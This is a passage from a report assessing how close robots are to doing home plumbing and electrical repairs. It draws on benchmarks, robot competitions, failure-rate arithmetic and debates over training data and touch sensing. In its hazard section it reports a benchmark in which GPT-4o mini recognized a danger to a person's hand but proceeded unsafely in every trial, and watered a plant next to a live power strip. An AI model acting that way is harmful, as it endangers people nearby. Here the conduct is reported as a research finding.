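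The comparison model was also a weak baseline because it began with random settings, whereas most VLAs, including Helix 02, begin with a network that has already learned from the web. The jump from 8% to 56% therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual starting point. A comparison with Helix 02 gives a little evidence on that. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 achieved the same success rate across 30 homes as Helix 02 had at a single site, with half as much chore-specific data.

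*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from 极客公园, another Chinese technology outlet, reported that others in the industry say Figure's model doesn't really generalize. Some of this disagreement could be about what "generalize" means. A robot that can make a bed in 30 unfamiliar bedrooms has generalized to new homes, but it hasn't shown that it can do a chore it wasn't trained to do.

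The "scaling law" in that headline is Figure's finding that more human data predictably improves the model. The company trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and found that errors in predicting the robot's next movements fell smoothly with each doubling. It could forecast the largest model's error very accurately from the smaller ones. This is encouraging for anyone planning to spend money on data, but the law predicts errors on recordings and can't be used to predict how many more beds the robot will make, let alone when a robot could replace a valve.

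### Why robots can also fail 88% of the time

A much worse figure circulated in 2026, that robots fail at 88% of household tasks. Stanford University's annual AI Index helped to spread it, and it appears to come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition that used no physical robots. Teams trained models to control a simulated robot with wheels and two arms as it attempted 50 household activities, such as picking up trash and cooking hot dogs, and the simulator checked the results. The organizers supplied 10,000 demonstrations.

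The winning team adapted π0.5, the same model that had done well in three real homes. The team earned about 26% of the available points when partial progress counted. It fully completed 12% of the tasks, which is the widely reported success rate.

These results are more consistent than they seem, because the tests differed. The BEHAVIOR tasks were long, often lasting several minutes and involving many objects in several rooms. By the arithmetic used for the valve job, a robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only 12% of twenty-step jobs. The same robot would score fairly well on a short task with partial credit. The competition also required one robot to attempt 50 activities, while Figure chose three. And π0.5 had been trained on data from real cameras and robot arms, so the simulator differed from its training conditions.

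Success rates depend so heavily on the task that neither number is a good estimate of how often robots succeed at household tasks in general. For a repair forecast, the competition is the better guide to what happens when jobs get long and varied, while Helix 2.5, which is about a year more recent, better shows what a well-funded company can do in a real house when it concentrates on a few jobs.

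### What breaks a VLA

Many VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO-Plus, a harder version from 2025, varies seven things, including lighting, object layout, the wording of the instruction, camera position and the robot's starting posture. Modest changes to the camera position or starting posture cut success from about 95% to below 30%. Changes to the lighting and background lowered success less.

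Changing the wording also had little effect, because the models often ignored the instruction. A second variant, LIBERO-PRO, showed the same behavior. When the researchers replaced the object a model was supposed to pick up with an irrelevant one, the model still made the grasping motion. Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks could fall to zero, apparently because they had memorized a movement for each scene.

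A robot with this habit would be dangerous in a house. If asked to disconnect the cold supply, it might reach for the valve on the right because the cold valve was on that side in its training data.

However, the habit isn't inherent to VLAs. The models in these tests had trained on many near-identical versions of the same few scenes, which encourages memorization. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 for this by putting five objects in front of the robot and asking for the one farthest away. A robot that ignored the request would pick the right object about 20% of the time. π0.5 picked it 86% of the time for familiar types of object. For types missing from its training data, such as a funnel and a pair of safety goggles, it moved the right object into a drawer in 94% of trials. When the researchers trained the model without data from robot arms in many other homes, that figure fell to 31%.

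A model trained on too little data can still fail with new objects. When NVIDIA tested its humanoid model GR00T N1.5 on ten objects absent from its pretraining, the robot picked up and placed them correctly in 15% of trials, up from zero for the previous version. The evidence suggests that a VLA's ability to cope with change depends on how varied its training was, and that a good score in one kitchen is almost useless for predicting its score in another.

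### From tidying a home to repairing one

Since 2024, two companies using different robots and different data have shown that a robot can enter an unfamiliar home and do a few familiar chores there. These experiments weaken the argument that robots will need separate training for every house, although in 2024 it was reasonable to think that differences between homes would keep robots out of them for a long time. Forecasts of repair robots that rested mainly on the variety of buildings should probably be moved earlier.

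Parts of the valve job resemble tasks Helix 2.5 did. Clearing and refilling the cabinet is much like collecting toys, which the robot finished 40% of the time. A repair robot would also have to get its body into an awkward position near the work, as Figure's robot did when making a bed in a narrow room.

The robot's ability to recover is also promising. In Figure's footage, it missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again. But retrying works unusually well for tidying, because the robot can pick up a toy it has dropped. A copper pipe that twists while the robot is loosening a nut may be ruined on the first attempt. A robot that gets several tries at a chore can therefore have a high success rate and still fail at a repair that needs equally accurate movements.

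A camera could also show whether a chore was finished, for example, whether the toys were in the basket. A slow leak or a loose wire may not be visible, so a repair robot would have to test its work by touch and by waiting, and know when the result was good enough to leave.

The tasks in the 30 homes also required little force and no tools. Figure's robot has unscrewed a bottle cap, which takes two hands and a controlled grip, but a bottle cap is designed to open easily, unlike a corroded compression nut. Even a robot that scored perfectly on towels might not be able to hold one wrench still while pulling hard on another behind a drainpipe, where its cameras can't see.

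## Experiments on connectors, force, tools and hazards

Researchers have tested robots on many of the individual skills a plumber or electrician uses, such as pushing in a plug, turning a nut, driving a screw and closing a valve. These tasks require more force and precision than folding towels, but most of the tests take place on an uncluttered table.

### Epoch AI's ratings in February 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the broadest review of such tests. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and looked for the best robot at each one, whatever its shape. They ignored scripted and teleoperated machines. They then considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and gave each task one of five ratings:

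| Rating | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer case, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the abilities, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
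| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real, within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |

None of these is a plumbing or electrical job, but the cable task comes close. A robot would have to connect a data cable, a power cable and an external cable such as HDMI to a desktop computer with its parts already mounted, and the computer would then have to start. Rivière and Denain chose it because a computer case is cramped and hard to see into. No robot had tried the whole task. In one experiment a robot inserted four kinds of connector successfully every time, but it took 27 seconds for each, and the connectors were rigid, while flexible cables twist and sag. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug flexible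 cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. That figure is the company's own, and it covers one operation on a product CATL makes itself.

Furniture assembly was much further behind. The robot that came closest, at Berkeley, held planks in place while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

Robots had done better with small objects. They had put earphones into a charging case, laced shoes and turned keys in locks, usually taking three to five times as long as a person. But no developer had shown its robot using a lock it hadn't trained on. In one demonstration, the robot turned the key to the correct orientation without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock.

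Across the review, robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain don't think this is the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day or do chores while its owner is out. This seems right for laundry, and perhaps for a building site at night, but it is less convincing for repairs. The water stays off during work on a valve, so if a plumber would take an hour, a robot five times slower would leave the water off for five hours.

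### Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson offered medals for 15 everyday tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Each of the five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work) had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Each medal would go to the first team to send an uncut, normal-speed video of an autonomous robot doing the task in no more than ten times Holson's own time. Winning a medal is therefore much like meeting the first threshold, demonstration, except that the task is a chore and not a trade job.

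Holson picked tasks to expose four weaknesses of robots that learn from teleoperation. Operators couldn't feel forces at the robot's wrists and had little control over individual fingers. The hands had no sense of touch, and Holson guessed from videos that movements were accurate only to within one to three centimeters. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks.

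Robots completed most of the 15 tasks in about three months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 2025) shows the company's robots going through a self-closing door, using a key, spreading peanut butter and scrubbing a greasy pan. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the tasks. That count includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool, and the company admits this was against the rules. For most tasks, the company had collected less than nine hours of new data.

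The robots had cameras but no force sensors, and Holson thinks they judged force by watching how the objects and the rubber on their fingers bent. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators," and he shortened his timeline for home robots. This list of things robots couldn't do shrank quickly, which is a reason to doubt similar lists as evidence that trade robots are far off.

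But a robot can earn a medal with one good video. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and completed 72% of the work when partial progress counted. Holson warned that a different table, lighting or sock might be enough to make them fail. Physical Intelligence also trained a comparison model for these tasks without the earlier, large-scale training on robot data, and it succeeded at none of them.

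Holson then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk, putting a duvet into its cover, sorting a hand of cards while holding them, and getting into a car and buckling the seat belt. The task closest to trade work is driving a nail with an ordinary hammer until the head is flush with the wood, which requires speed and a strong grip on the handle.

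In 2026, robots came close to completing two of the new tasks. Figure's robot made beds in strangers' homes, but it arranged pillows and a duvet, while Holson also wants a top and a bottom sheet. Robots also hammered nails in a contest in Beijing, with results described below. Robots have made more progress on the tasks left from the first set. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), a brief news item, says that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a robot peel an orange with its hands alone and use a key 25% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, but it gives no success rates.

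### Plugs and cables

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included eight new contests for robot hands. In one, a robot had five minutes to plug eight USB cables into chargers. It had to see which way up each plug was and then press hard enough to seat it, according to 央视网's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会线缆连接预赛完赛 14支队伍进入决赛* (2026), a report from Chinese state television. Autonomous robots earned one point per cable, and remote-controlled robots earned half a point.

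北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026), a Beijing newspaper report, lists the four contests that autonomous teams won, and the cable contest isn't one of them. If the final used the same scoring, the remote-controlled winner earned at most four points, so no autonomous robot can have connected more than four cables in five minutes. The ports were also out in the open, so the result is no reason to raise Epoch's rating for cables in a computer case.

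Laboratory results are better but still far from what a customer would accept. *RATE* (2026) describes a method that uses touch sensors to guide a robot's movements. It reports success rates of 75% for inserting a USB connector and 60% for inserting a plug, with 20 trials of each. *RATE* also measured how far the soft touch sensor deformed, to check whether the robot had pressed too hard. Ten of the 12 successful plug insertions stayed within the limit, so half of the 20 plug attempts both worked and were gentle enough.

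Touch sensors can help a lot when the robot's cameras can't see the point of contact. In *LuxTac* (2026), a robot put a peg in a hole in 6 of 15 trials with vision alone and 13 of 15 with touch sensors added. The same sensors hardly helped it sort smooth cubes from dotted ones. *RT²C* (2026) compares eight systems on ten tasks for a robot hand. The touch-based system it introduces succeeded in 90% of attempts with a light bulb but only 30% with a bottle cap. π0, an older model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 85% and 45%. These results are too mixed to show that touch sensors are always worth adding, and roboticists disagree about whether cameras can replace them.

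### Nuts and screws

The most useful test for a forecast about repairs may be one on electric cars. *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026) describes a robot that removes screws and nuts with a powered nut-runner. The researchers tested it in three ways: with a person teaching it where each fastener was, with the robot finding the fasteners itself in one camera scan, and with the robot also correcting its aim after the scan as it got close.

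| Method | Fasteners removed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Positions taught by a person | 97% | 24 minutes |
| One camera scan | 57% | 29 minutes |
| Camera scan, corrected close up | 83% | 36 minutes |
| Person doing the work | 100% | 17 minutes |

A factory can use taught positions because each car is the same as the last, but a robot doing repairs usually can't. If a job involved removing ten nuts with only one try at each, the robot would finish about 74% of jobs with taught positions, 15% with the corrected scan and fewer than 1% with the single scan. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, describes the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026).

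In the car experiment, the robot removed 47% of fasteners with a 2.5-inch extension on the nut-runner and 97% with a 6-inch extension, because the longer tool could flex and move in a spiral to find the nut. This suggests that some failures have simple mechanical fixes, although there is often no room for a longer tool under a sink.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) explains that screwdrivers are harder to use than wrenches because a screwdriver can tilt and slip out of the screw, while a thread holds a nut in line as it turns. The researchers first trained a robot hand in simulation, then had it imitate 72 real recordings of two to three minutes each. The hand made more progress with the screwdriver when it had touch sensors or a record of its recent movements.

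By August an autonomous robot could use an electric screwdriver well enough to win the power-tool contest in Beijing. The winning team told 北京日报 that its robot lined up the bit with the screw to within 0.1 millimeters. The robot also monitored the turning force so it would stop when the screw was tight, and it detected and corrected crooked screws. The arena's lights had interfered with its work in the preliminary round, but after more training it could work with the main lights off.

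This result, more than any other, makes Epoch's ratings out of date. Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly in the lowest category partly because no robot had shown it could use the tools, and now one has. The other abilities they asked for, such as handling parts of many shapes and following a long plan for unfamiliar furniture, are still missing, so a revised rating would probably be only one level higher.

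Robots can also fail at this work because they lack a simple fact. *HexaShell* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes code to control a robot. In one test, probably in simulation, the robot had to screw three nuts onto bolts. Across 20 failed attempts, 150 of its 474 turns were counterclockwise, which undid its own work. The researchers then gave the model written instructions explaining that counterclockwise turns loosen a nut and how high a properly seated nut should be. In one run with those instructions, the robot seated all three nuts in less than a quarter of the time allowed. This kind of missing knowledge is easy to supply because someone has to write it down only once.

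None of these experiments involved stripping a wire, joining a pipe or freeing a corroded fitting. The nuts were also in good condition, so the results may not apply to a nut that has been under a sink for thirty years.

### Hammers and valves

In the Beijing nail contest, each robot stood at a table with a hammer in its right hand and a nail in its left, and had five minutes to drive as many nails as it could into marked points on a board. The head judge, Wang Shilong, told 央视新闻 (2026), the news service of Chinese state television, that many nails went in crooked and didn't count.

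Robots missed even when a team member wearing control gloves directed every movement remotely, according to Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026). Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford, explained there that a robot has trouble applying force through a tool's handle because its hand touches only a small area of it.

This matters for supervised service, which may rely on remote operators to make up for weak AI. If a skilled operator can't get the robot to drive a nail straight, the problem is the robot's hand and how much the operator can feel, and a better AI model alone won't fix it.

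Another contest, at a Beijing fire station, was closer to the valve job. The robots had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, find and shut three valves of different types, and put out a fire with an extinguisher. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) reports that three of the 12 teams competing that Sunday finished. Rain and changing light caused some of the failures. One robot that finished was slow by a firefighter's standards and needed two tries to line up its hand with the extinguisher. Another team's robot completed one of the three tasks.

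A 25% success rate is low, but the test was harder than most. It took place outdoors, the organizers chose the valves at random, and the robots had to finish all three tasks. Plumbers also have to find and close an unfamiliar valve when they shut off the water at the main. But the valves at the fire station had presumably not seized, and the teams could adjust their robots shortly before each run.

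### The arithmetic of a 40-step job

These success rates are for single actions or short tasks. The valve job has seven steps, but each consists of smaller actions that can go wrong, such as fitting a wrench to a nut or testing whether a handle will turn. Forty actions is a reasonable guess for the whole job. If a robot gets each one right with probability p, notices and fixes a share r of its errors, and the errors are independent, then its job success rate over n actions is:

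(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If a robot gets 99% of actions right and can't recover from errors, it finishes 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of jobs that take 40 actions. To finish 95% of them, it would need to get about 99.87% of actions right, or make one mistake in roughly 780 actions. If it can fix 80% of its errors, it finishes about 92% of jobs with 99% of actions right.

| Actions done right first time | No recovery | Fixes half of errors | Fixes 80% of errors |
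|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 36% | 67% |
| 99% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

A success rate of 95% per job is a fair minimum for paid work. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, proposes a slightly higher rate for a robot in a commercial kitchen. It also proposes at most about one human takeover per hour at busy times and hundreds of hours between breakdowns. A repair robot that completed 95% of jobs but flooded the kitchen in the other 5% would still not be commercially viable, so its rare failures would also need to be harmless.

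The assumption of independent errors is probably too pessimistic, because failures tend to cluster in difficult houses. Suppose a robot makes mistakes in 0.1% of actions in half of the houses it visits and 1.9% in the other half. It still succeeds at 99% of actions on average, but it would finish about 71% of jobs instead of 67%. In the easier houses, it would finish 96%. A company that could identify those houses from photographs could start selling repairs long before its robots could handle the rest.

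The table also shows why recovering from errors is valuable. A robot that is right 99% of the time can reach a 95% job success rate by learning to fix 87% of its errors, with no improvement in its first attempts. But it must first notice those errors, which Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, considers the hardest part of the work, harder than planning or carrying out the movements.

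There is some progress in detecting and recovering from failures. The survey of robot hands cites one project in which a separate check triggered another try whenever the robot failed, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in places they hadn't seen. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested whether general AI models could supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA). Newer models were better at recognizing when the VLA's next movement was going to fail. Their supervision still made results slightly worse overall on tasks the VLA could already do, because they interfered when they shouldn't have. The strongest models did help on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone.

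### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

An electrician's robot would also have to avoid electrocuting anyone. Press reports often cite a 64% safety figure. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, took it from Stanford's AI Index and described it as the rate at which the leading model completed tasks safely despite electrical, fire, chemical and human-related dangers. The figure comes from *ResponsibleRobotBench*, a set of simulated tasks, and it measures something narrower than robot safety.

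*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested general AI models as planners. Each model chose from ready-made skills, such as grasping, placing and pouring, and software carried them out with a simulated robot arm. In a typical task, the robot has to water a plant near a live power strip, so the model should move the strip first. The best of the five models, GPT-4o, safely finished 63% of the electrical tasks, 43% of those with fire or chemicals and 88% of those with a person nearby, an average of 64%.

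GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would very likely score higher. How the models failed is more informative than the score. When the task was to cut fruit with a person's hand in the way, GPT-4o mini recognized the danger in all 100 trials, but it never asked the person for help and went ahead unsafely every time. In one version of the watering task, it planned to put the power strip somewhere safe but did not pick it up first in 52 of 100 trials, and in 32 of those it watered the plant anyway.

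This model became less safe when the watering can was easier to grasp. It watered the plant in every trial instead of 64% of them, but its rate of safe success dropped from 36% to zero. It had apparently been safe partly because it was slow or clumsy. GPT-4o became both more successful and safer with the easier grasp, so better handling doesn't always reduce safety, but a repair company couldn't assume that a more skillful robot would be safer.

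When the researchers added explicit safety instructions to four tasks, GPT-4o more often left the scene safe but the job unfinished, and its rate of safe success fell by 38 percentage points. A robot electrician that refuses to touch a box it isn't sure about is much better than one that guesses, but it still doesn't repair the customer's outlet.

The best results also depended on human help. In the tasks with a person nearby, GPT-4o reached 88% when it could ask for help, but without that option no model finished any of the tasks safely. This suggests that supervised service could be reasonably safe well before competitive service is, as long as the robot asks for help at the right moments.

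### When a humanoid falls

Chris Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that humanoids are also dangerous without supervision because they are heavy enough to injure people if they break down or fall. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) reports that two robots in Beijing ran the 100 meters faster than Usain Bolt's world record, then hit a thick mat because they couldn't brake properly. Nature reports that another robot broke apart against a wall and one caught fire at the finish line.

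Holson thinks a humanoid repair robot is dangerous because it has to stay upright, even if it never needs to run. When it starts to tip, it has to swing a leg under itself very quickly, which takes a lot of energy, and the leg could hit anyone standing in the way. Cutting the power doesn't help, because a humanoid without power falls down, whereas an industrial arm usually stops when someone presses the emergency button.

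The usual safety rules for machines therefore don't fit balancing robots well. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. Homes are harder to write rules for, because children, pets and visitors don't get safety training. Aya Durbin, who leads work on the Atlas humanoid at Boston Dynamics, told Nature that leaving such a robot in a home is dangerous until there are rules and standards. She also said designers should make robots lower themselves to the ground in a controlled way when something fails. Holson suspects the industry instead plans to make humanoids so useful that society accepts the risk, as it does with cars.

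He prefers robots with arms and a head on a wheeled base, which can stop without falling over. A wheeled base would be fine in front of most kitchen sinks, but if the main shut-off were in the basement, someone else would have to go down the stairs to reach it.

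## Arguments about training data, touch and faster research

Robots can fold towels in an unfamiliar house, but freeing a corroded nut is much harder. Forecasts of when robots will be able to do such repairs depend on whether they can get enough training data, whether they need a sense of touch, and whether AI that does research will speed up robotics.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, made a widely repeated estimate of how much less training data robots have than chatbots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he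 wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be available in 100,000 years.

Goldberg cites a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the first number and doesn't show the conversion. A rough version can be worked out by assuming that a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 86,000 years to read them.

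Goldberg doesn't mean the 100,000 years as a forecast. He accepts that robots trained mostly on data will eventually prevail and disputes only how soon. The comparison also has a weakness, because nobody knows how much data a plumbing robot needs. It may need less than ChatGPT, whose training covers law, poetry and dozens of languages. An apprentice electrician learns the trade in 8,000 to 10,000 paid hours, or about one year of continuous recording. Even counting the eighteen or so years the apprentice has already spent handling objects, the total is about 20 years. So part of the gap comes from how inefficiently today's models learn, and better algorithms could shrink it without new data.

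Roboticists haven't settled whether "data will solve robotics and automation." They formally debated the question at a major robotics conference in May 2025, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

### Other sources of data

Teleoperation is a slow way to collect training data because eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). The replies to his estimate therefore rely on other sources of data.

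Video of people working is growing fastest. Goldberg estimated that YouTube held 35,000 years of video, but he thought exact finger movements were too hard to recover from flat pictures. Companies have since started recording their own video. At its September 2026 rate, Figure's Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase. If that increase applied to the upload rate, Index would reach 100,000 years in about six months. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours, or about 114 years, in its first month.

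These hours aren't equivalent to the ones Goldberg counted, because video of a person contains no commands for a robot's motors. Physical Intelligence found that its models learned to use human video only as their robot data became larger and more varied. Without that robot data, a model represented human and robot movements separately, but as the data increased, the two representations overlapped and the robots did better on tests of generalization. Human video therefore seems to make robot data more useful, but doesn't replace it.

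Figure's own results improved quickly, though. In September 2025 the company announced *Project Go-Big*, a plan to record people in buildings owned by Brookfield, a property investor with more than 100,000 homes. In the first result, a robot trained only on human video could walk to the fridge on command, which requires choosing a direction and a speed but no skill with the hands. A year later, training on human recordings raised Helix 2.5's success rate at household chores more than sixfold, to 56%, although Figure still had to add data for each chore. That result makes Goldberg's doubts about video look weaker than they did in 2025.

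Simulation costs little money and works well for walking and backflips. Goldberg thinks it is unreliable for hands because grip depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact shape of edges, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. He may be too pessimistic here as well, since the robot hand described earlier learned to use a screwdriver from simulation and only 72 real recordings. But a nut that has corroded for thirty years is much harder to simulate than a clean one.

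Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and recording what they do. He recommends conventional engineering, with separate parts that people can test and fix, to make a robot reliable enough to sell. In four years, Ambi's sorting machines collected 22 years of data from more than 100 million packages. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in about 12 years. This approach is hard to start in plumbing because a robot has to be useful in a house before anyone will pay to have it there. Supervised service might be one way to start, because a remote plumber could do the hard parts while the robot recorded them.

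### Filming repairs

In October 2026 HUMXN, an AI data company, launched a program that pays for home repairs in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami so that it can record them. The program covers plumbing, electrical work, heating, air conditioning, and duct and carpet cleaning. The homeowner pays nothing for an approved visit, and the technician wears recording equipment. HUMXN licenses the footage to AI and robotics companies.

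This footage is closer to what a repair robot needs than most recordings of household chores because it shows real service work, including what technicians check, which tools they use and how they decide the job is done. But Tech Times UK's *AI Firm Offers Free Home Repairs* (2026) notes that the program excludes emergencies and large renovations, and that most jobs must fit within about a day. A robot trained only on this footage might therefore never have seen an emergency such as a burst pipe.

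Other datasets are less suitable or much smaller. Tradeye (2026) offers more than 650 free clips of plumbing, electrical and heating work, which tradespeople filmed with smart glasses and narrated. The clips show installations in homes, so they probably contain little fault-finding. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) has 10,000 hours from workers' paid shifts in 11 countries, or about five hours for each of its 2,000 tasks. Its hand positions are accurate to within centimeters. A common copper supply pipe is about 1.6 centimeters across, so data like this could show where a plumber reached but not exactly how the wrench sat on the nut.

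Companies may also have trouble persuading the most skilled tradespeople to be filmed. *The Egocentric Gold Rush*, a newsletter essay by varunnair191587, argues that experienced tradespeople have the most valuable knowledge and are the most skeptical of wearing cameras. A licensed plumber in Chicago has much more power to refuse than the Indian textile factory worker, earning $90 a month, who told NPR that nobody had explained why she had to wear a camera (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026).

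### What the camera misses

Video doesn't record how hard a plumber is pushing on a stuck valve handle, yet the plumber relies on that force to know when to stop before the handle snaps. The plumber's hands also tend to hide the fitting at the most important moments. Rick Zhuang, who works on AI models of the physical world at Nvidia, told Shao that recognizing an activity is different from understanding exactly how a hand grips a tool. Some developers now ask for footage from the wrist, to see when the hand touches an object.

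A few companies do record force. Human Archive has workers wear pressure-measuring gloves, cameras and motion sensors. But Pulse 2.0's *Human Archive* reports more than 1,000 headsets in use and only a little over 50 devices for other kinds of data. Neura's suits also record touch, though the industry mostly collects pictures.

Rare faults are a separate problem, because even perfect recordings are not enough if they leave those faults out. If a fault turns up in one visit in 1,000, a company would have to record about 3,000 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Holson told Scientific American that people typically teach a robot a task by teleoperating it hundreds of times. To get even 100 examples of the fault, the company would need about 100,000 visits, or about two years of filming at 1,000 visits a week. If there were 300 such faults, each independent of the others,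 about 26% of visits would involve at least one.

But a repair company doesn't need hundreds of examples of every fault. An AI model can learn from manuals and forums what a rare fault looks like, and the robot may only have to recognize it and call a person. Technicians could also reproduce common versions of the fault in a workshop. A lack of examples should therefore delay competitive service more than supervised service.

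### Brooks on touch

In September 2025 Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum and the Baxter factory robot, argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the industry was collecting the wrong data. The industry's confidence comes from speech recognition, image labeling and chatbots, where networks learned from huge datasets with little human guidance. Brooks points out that people had carefully prepared the data in all three cases. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods engineers developed for telephone networks. Image networks are built to recognize a cat anywhere in the picture. Language models receive text as tokens.

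People have long been able to record speech, pictures and writing and send them to others, but Brooks says we can't properly capture, store or replay touch. He therefore thinks a robot can't use video to learn the part of dexterity that depends on touch.

His evidence includes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles with the matches, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

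The films also give some support to the view that robots can manage without touch, because the woman does light the match. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so a fourfold slowdown wouldn't rule out a useful machine. But she had spent her life learning to handle matches with working fingertips, and a robot trained on video has no such experience.

Brooks has a stake in this, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers with them when humanoids are coming. But he also cites academic work he finds promising. In one MIT project, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and feels some of the forces on the robot hand's joints, while its touch sensors record the contact as the person works.

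### The reply from cameras

One of the best replies to Brooks comes from his colleague Holson. Brooks's essay quotes Holson's list of robots' weaknesses, but within months robots without force sensors did most of Holson's tasks. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence and another company, Sunday Robotics, were betting on a wrist camera close enough to the fingers to see things squash and bend. He said a developer might prefer cameras because touch sensors are more delicate, more expensive and far less advanced.

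Figure has moved some way toward Brooks's position on touch. In Helix 02, released four months after his essay, palm cameras and fingertip sensors feed the network that controls the robot's body. But the videos people upload to Index presumably contain no touch data, so the robot would have to learn to interpret its fingertip sensors from a much smaller set of robot data.

A camera can estimate force from bending because, for small movements,

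F = kx

where F is the force, x is how far the material gives, and k is its stiffness. If a rubber fingertip gives by one millimeter under a force of one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, a nearby camera can see it. The method works best on soft things like bread, towels and rubber.

A robot relying on cameras alone would have difficulty loosening a corroded nut behind a drainpipe. The steel wrench and brass nut are so stiff that they barely move while the force rises from safe to damaging, and the wrench or the robot's own hand may block the view. When the nut gives way, the robot has to stop pulling almost at once. A camera taking 30 pictures a second could leave it 33 milliseconds behind, while a force sensor can take 1,000 readings a second.

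But here too, sensing force matters more than fingertip touch. The woman with numb fingertips could still feel force through her muscles, and a plumber pulling on a wrench relies heavily on that sense. A robot can measure such forces with sensors in its wrists or from the load on its motors. When it holds the valve with one wrench and turns the nut with another, the twist on the pipe is roughly the difference between the two torques. If it turns the nut with 40 newton-meters and holds the valve with 38, the pipe has to take about two. A robot with accurate enough sensors could track that difference in the dark.

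Fingertips matter more for delicate steps, such as finding the flat sides of the nut or starting a new nut without cross-threading it. A slim camera might do some of this work by reaching behind the drain, where a plumber's head won't fit. A company could also put sensors in the wrench.

Brooks is therefore probably right about robots that learn only from video and cannot measure force. His argument is much weaker against robots with force sensors and special tools. Their makers still have to collect recordings of force, which are scarce, so for repair work the dispute about touch is largely about data.

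### If AI does the research

AI models can already write code, run experiments on computers and analyze the results. If they took over most of that work in robotics, progress could be faster than past experience suggests.

Training methods would probably benefit first. Figure found that its models' errors on recordings fell predictably as data grew, so an AI could test thousands of methods on stored recordings and keep the best, without moving a robot. An AI could also improve simulations, for example by adjusting a simulated nut until it behaved like a real one, then letting many copies of the robot practice on it. Figure already trains its balance controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. For hardware, an AI could compare many finger designs on a computer before anyone made one.

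Some of this is already happening on a small scale. Memories.ai uses AI models to label the actions in its videos so that people don't have to watch them all. Zhuang says human review is still essential when movements are subtle or partly hidden. In the nut-and-bolt experiment described earlier, an AI model wrote the robot's control code.

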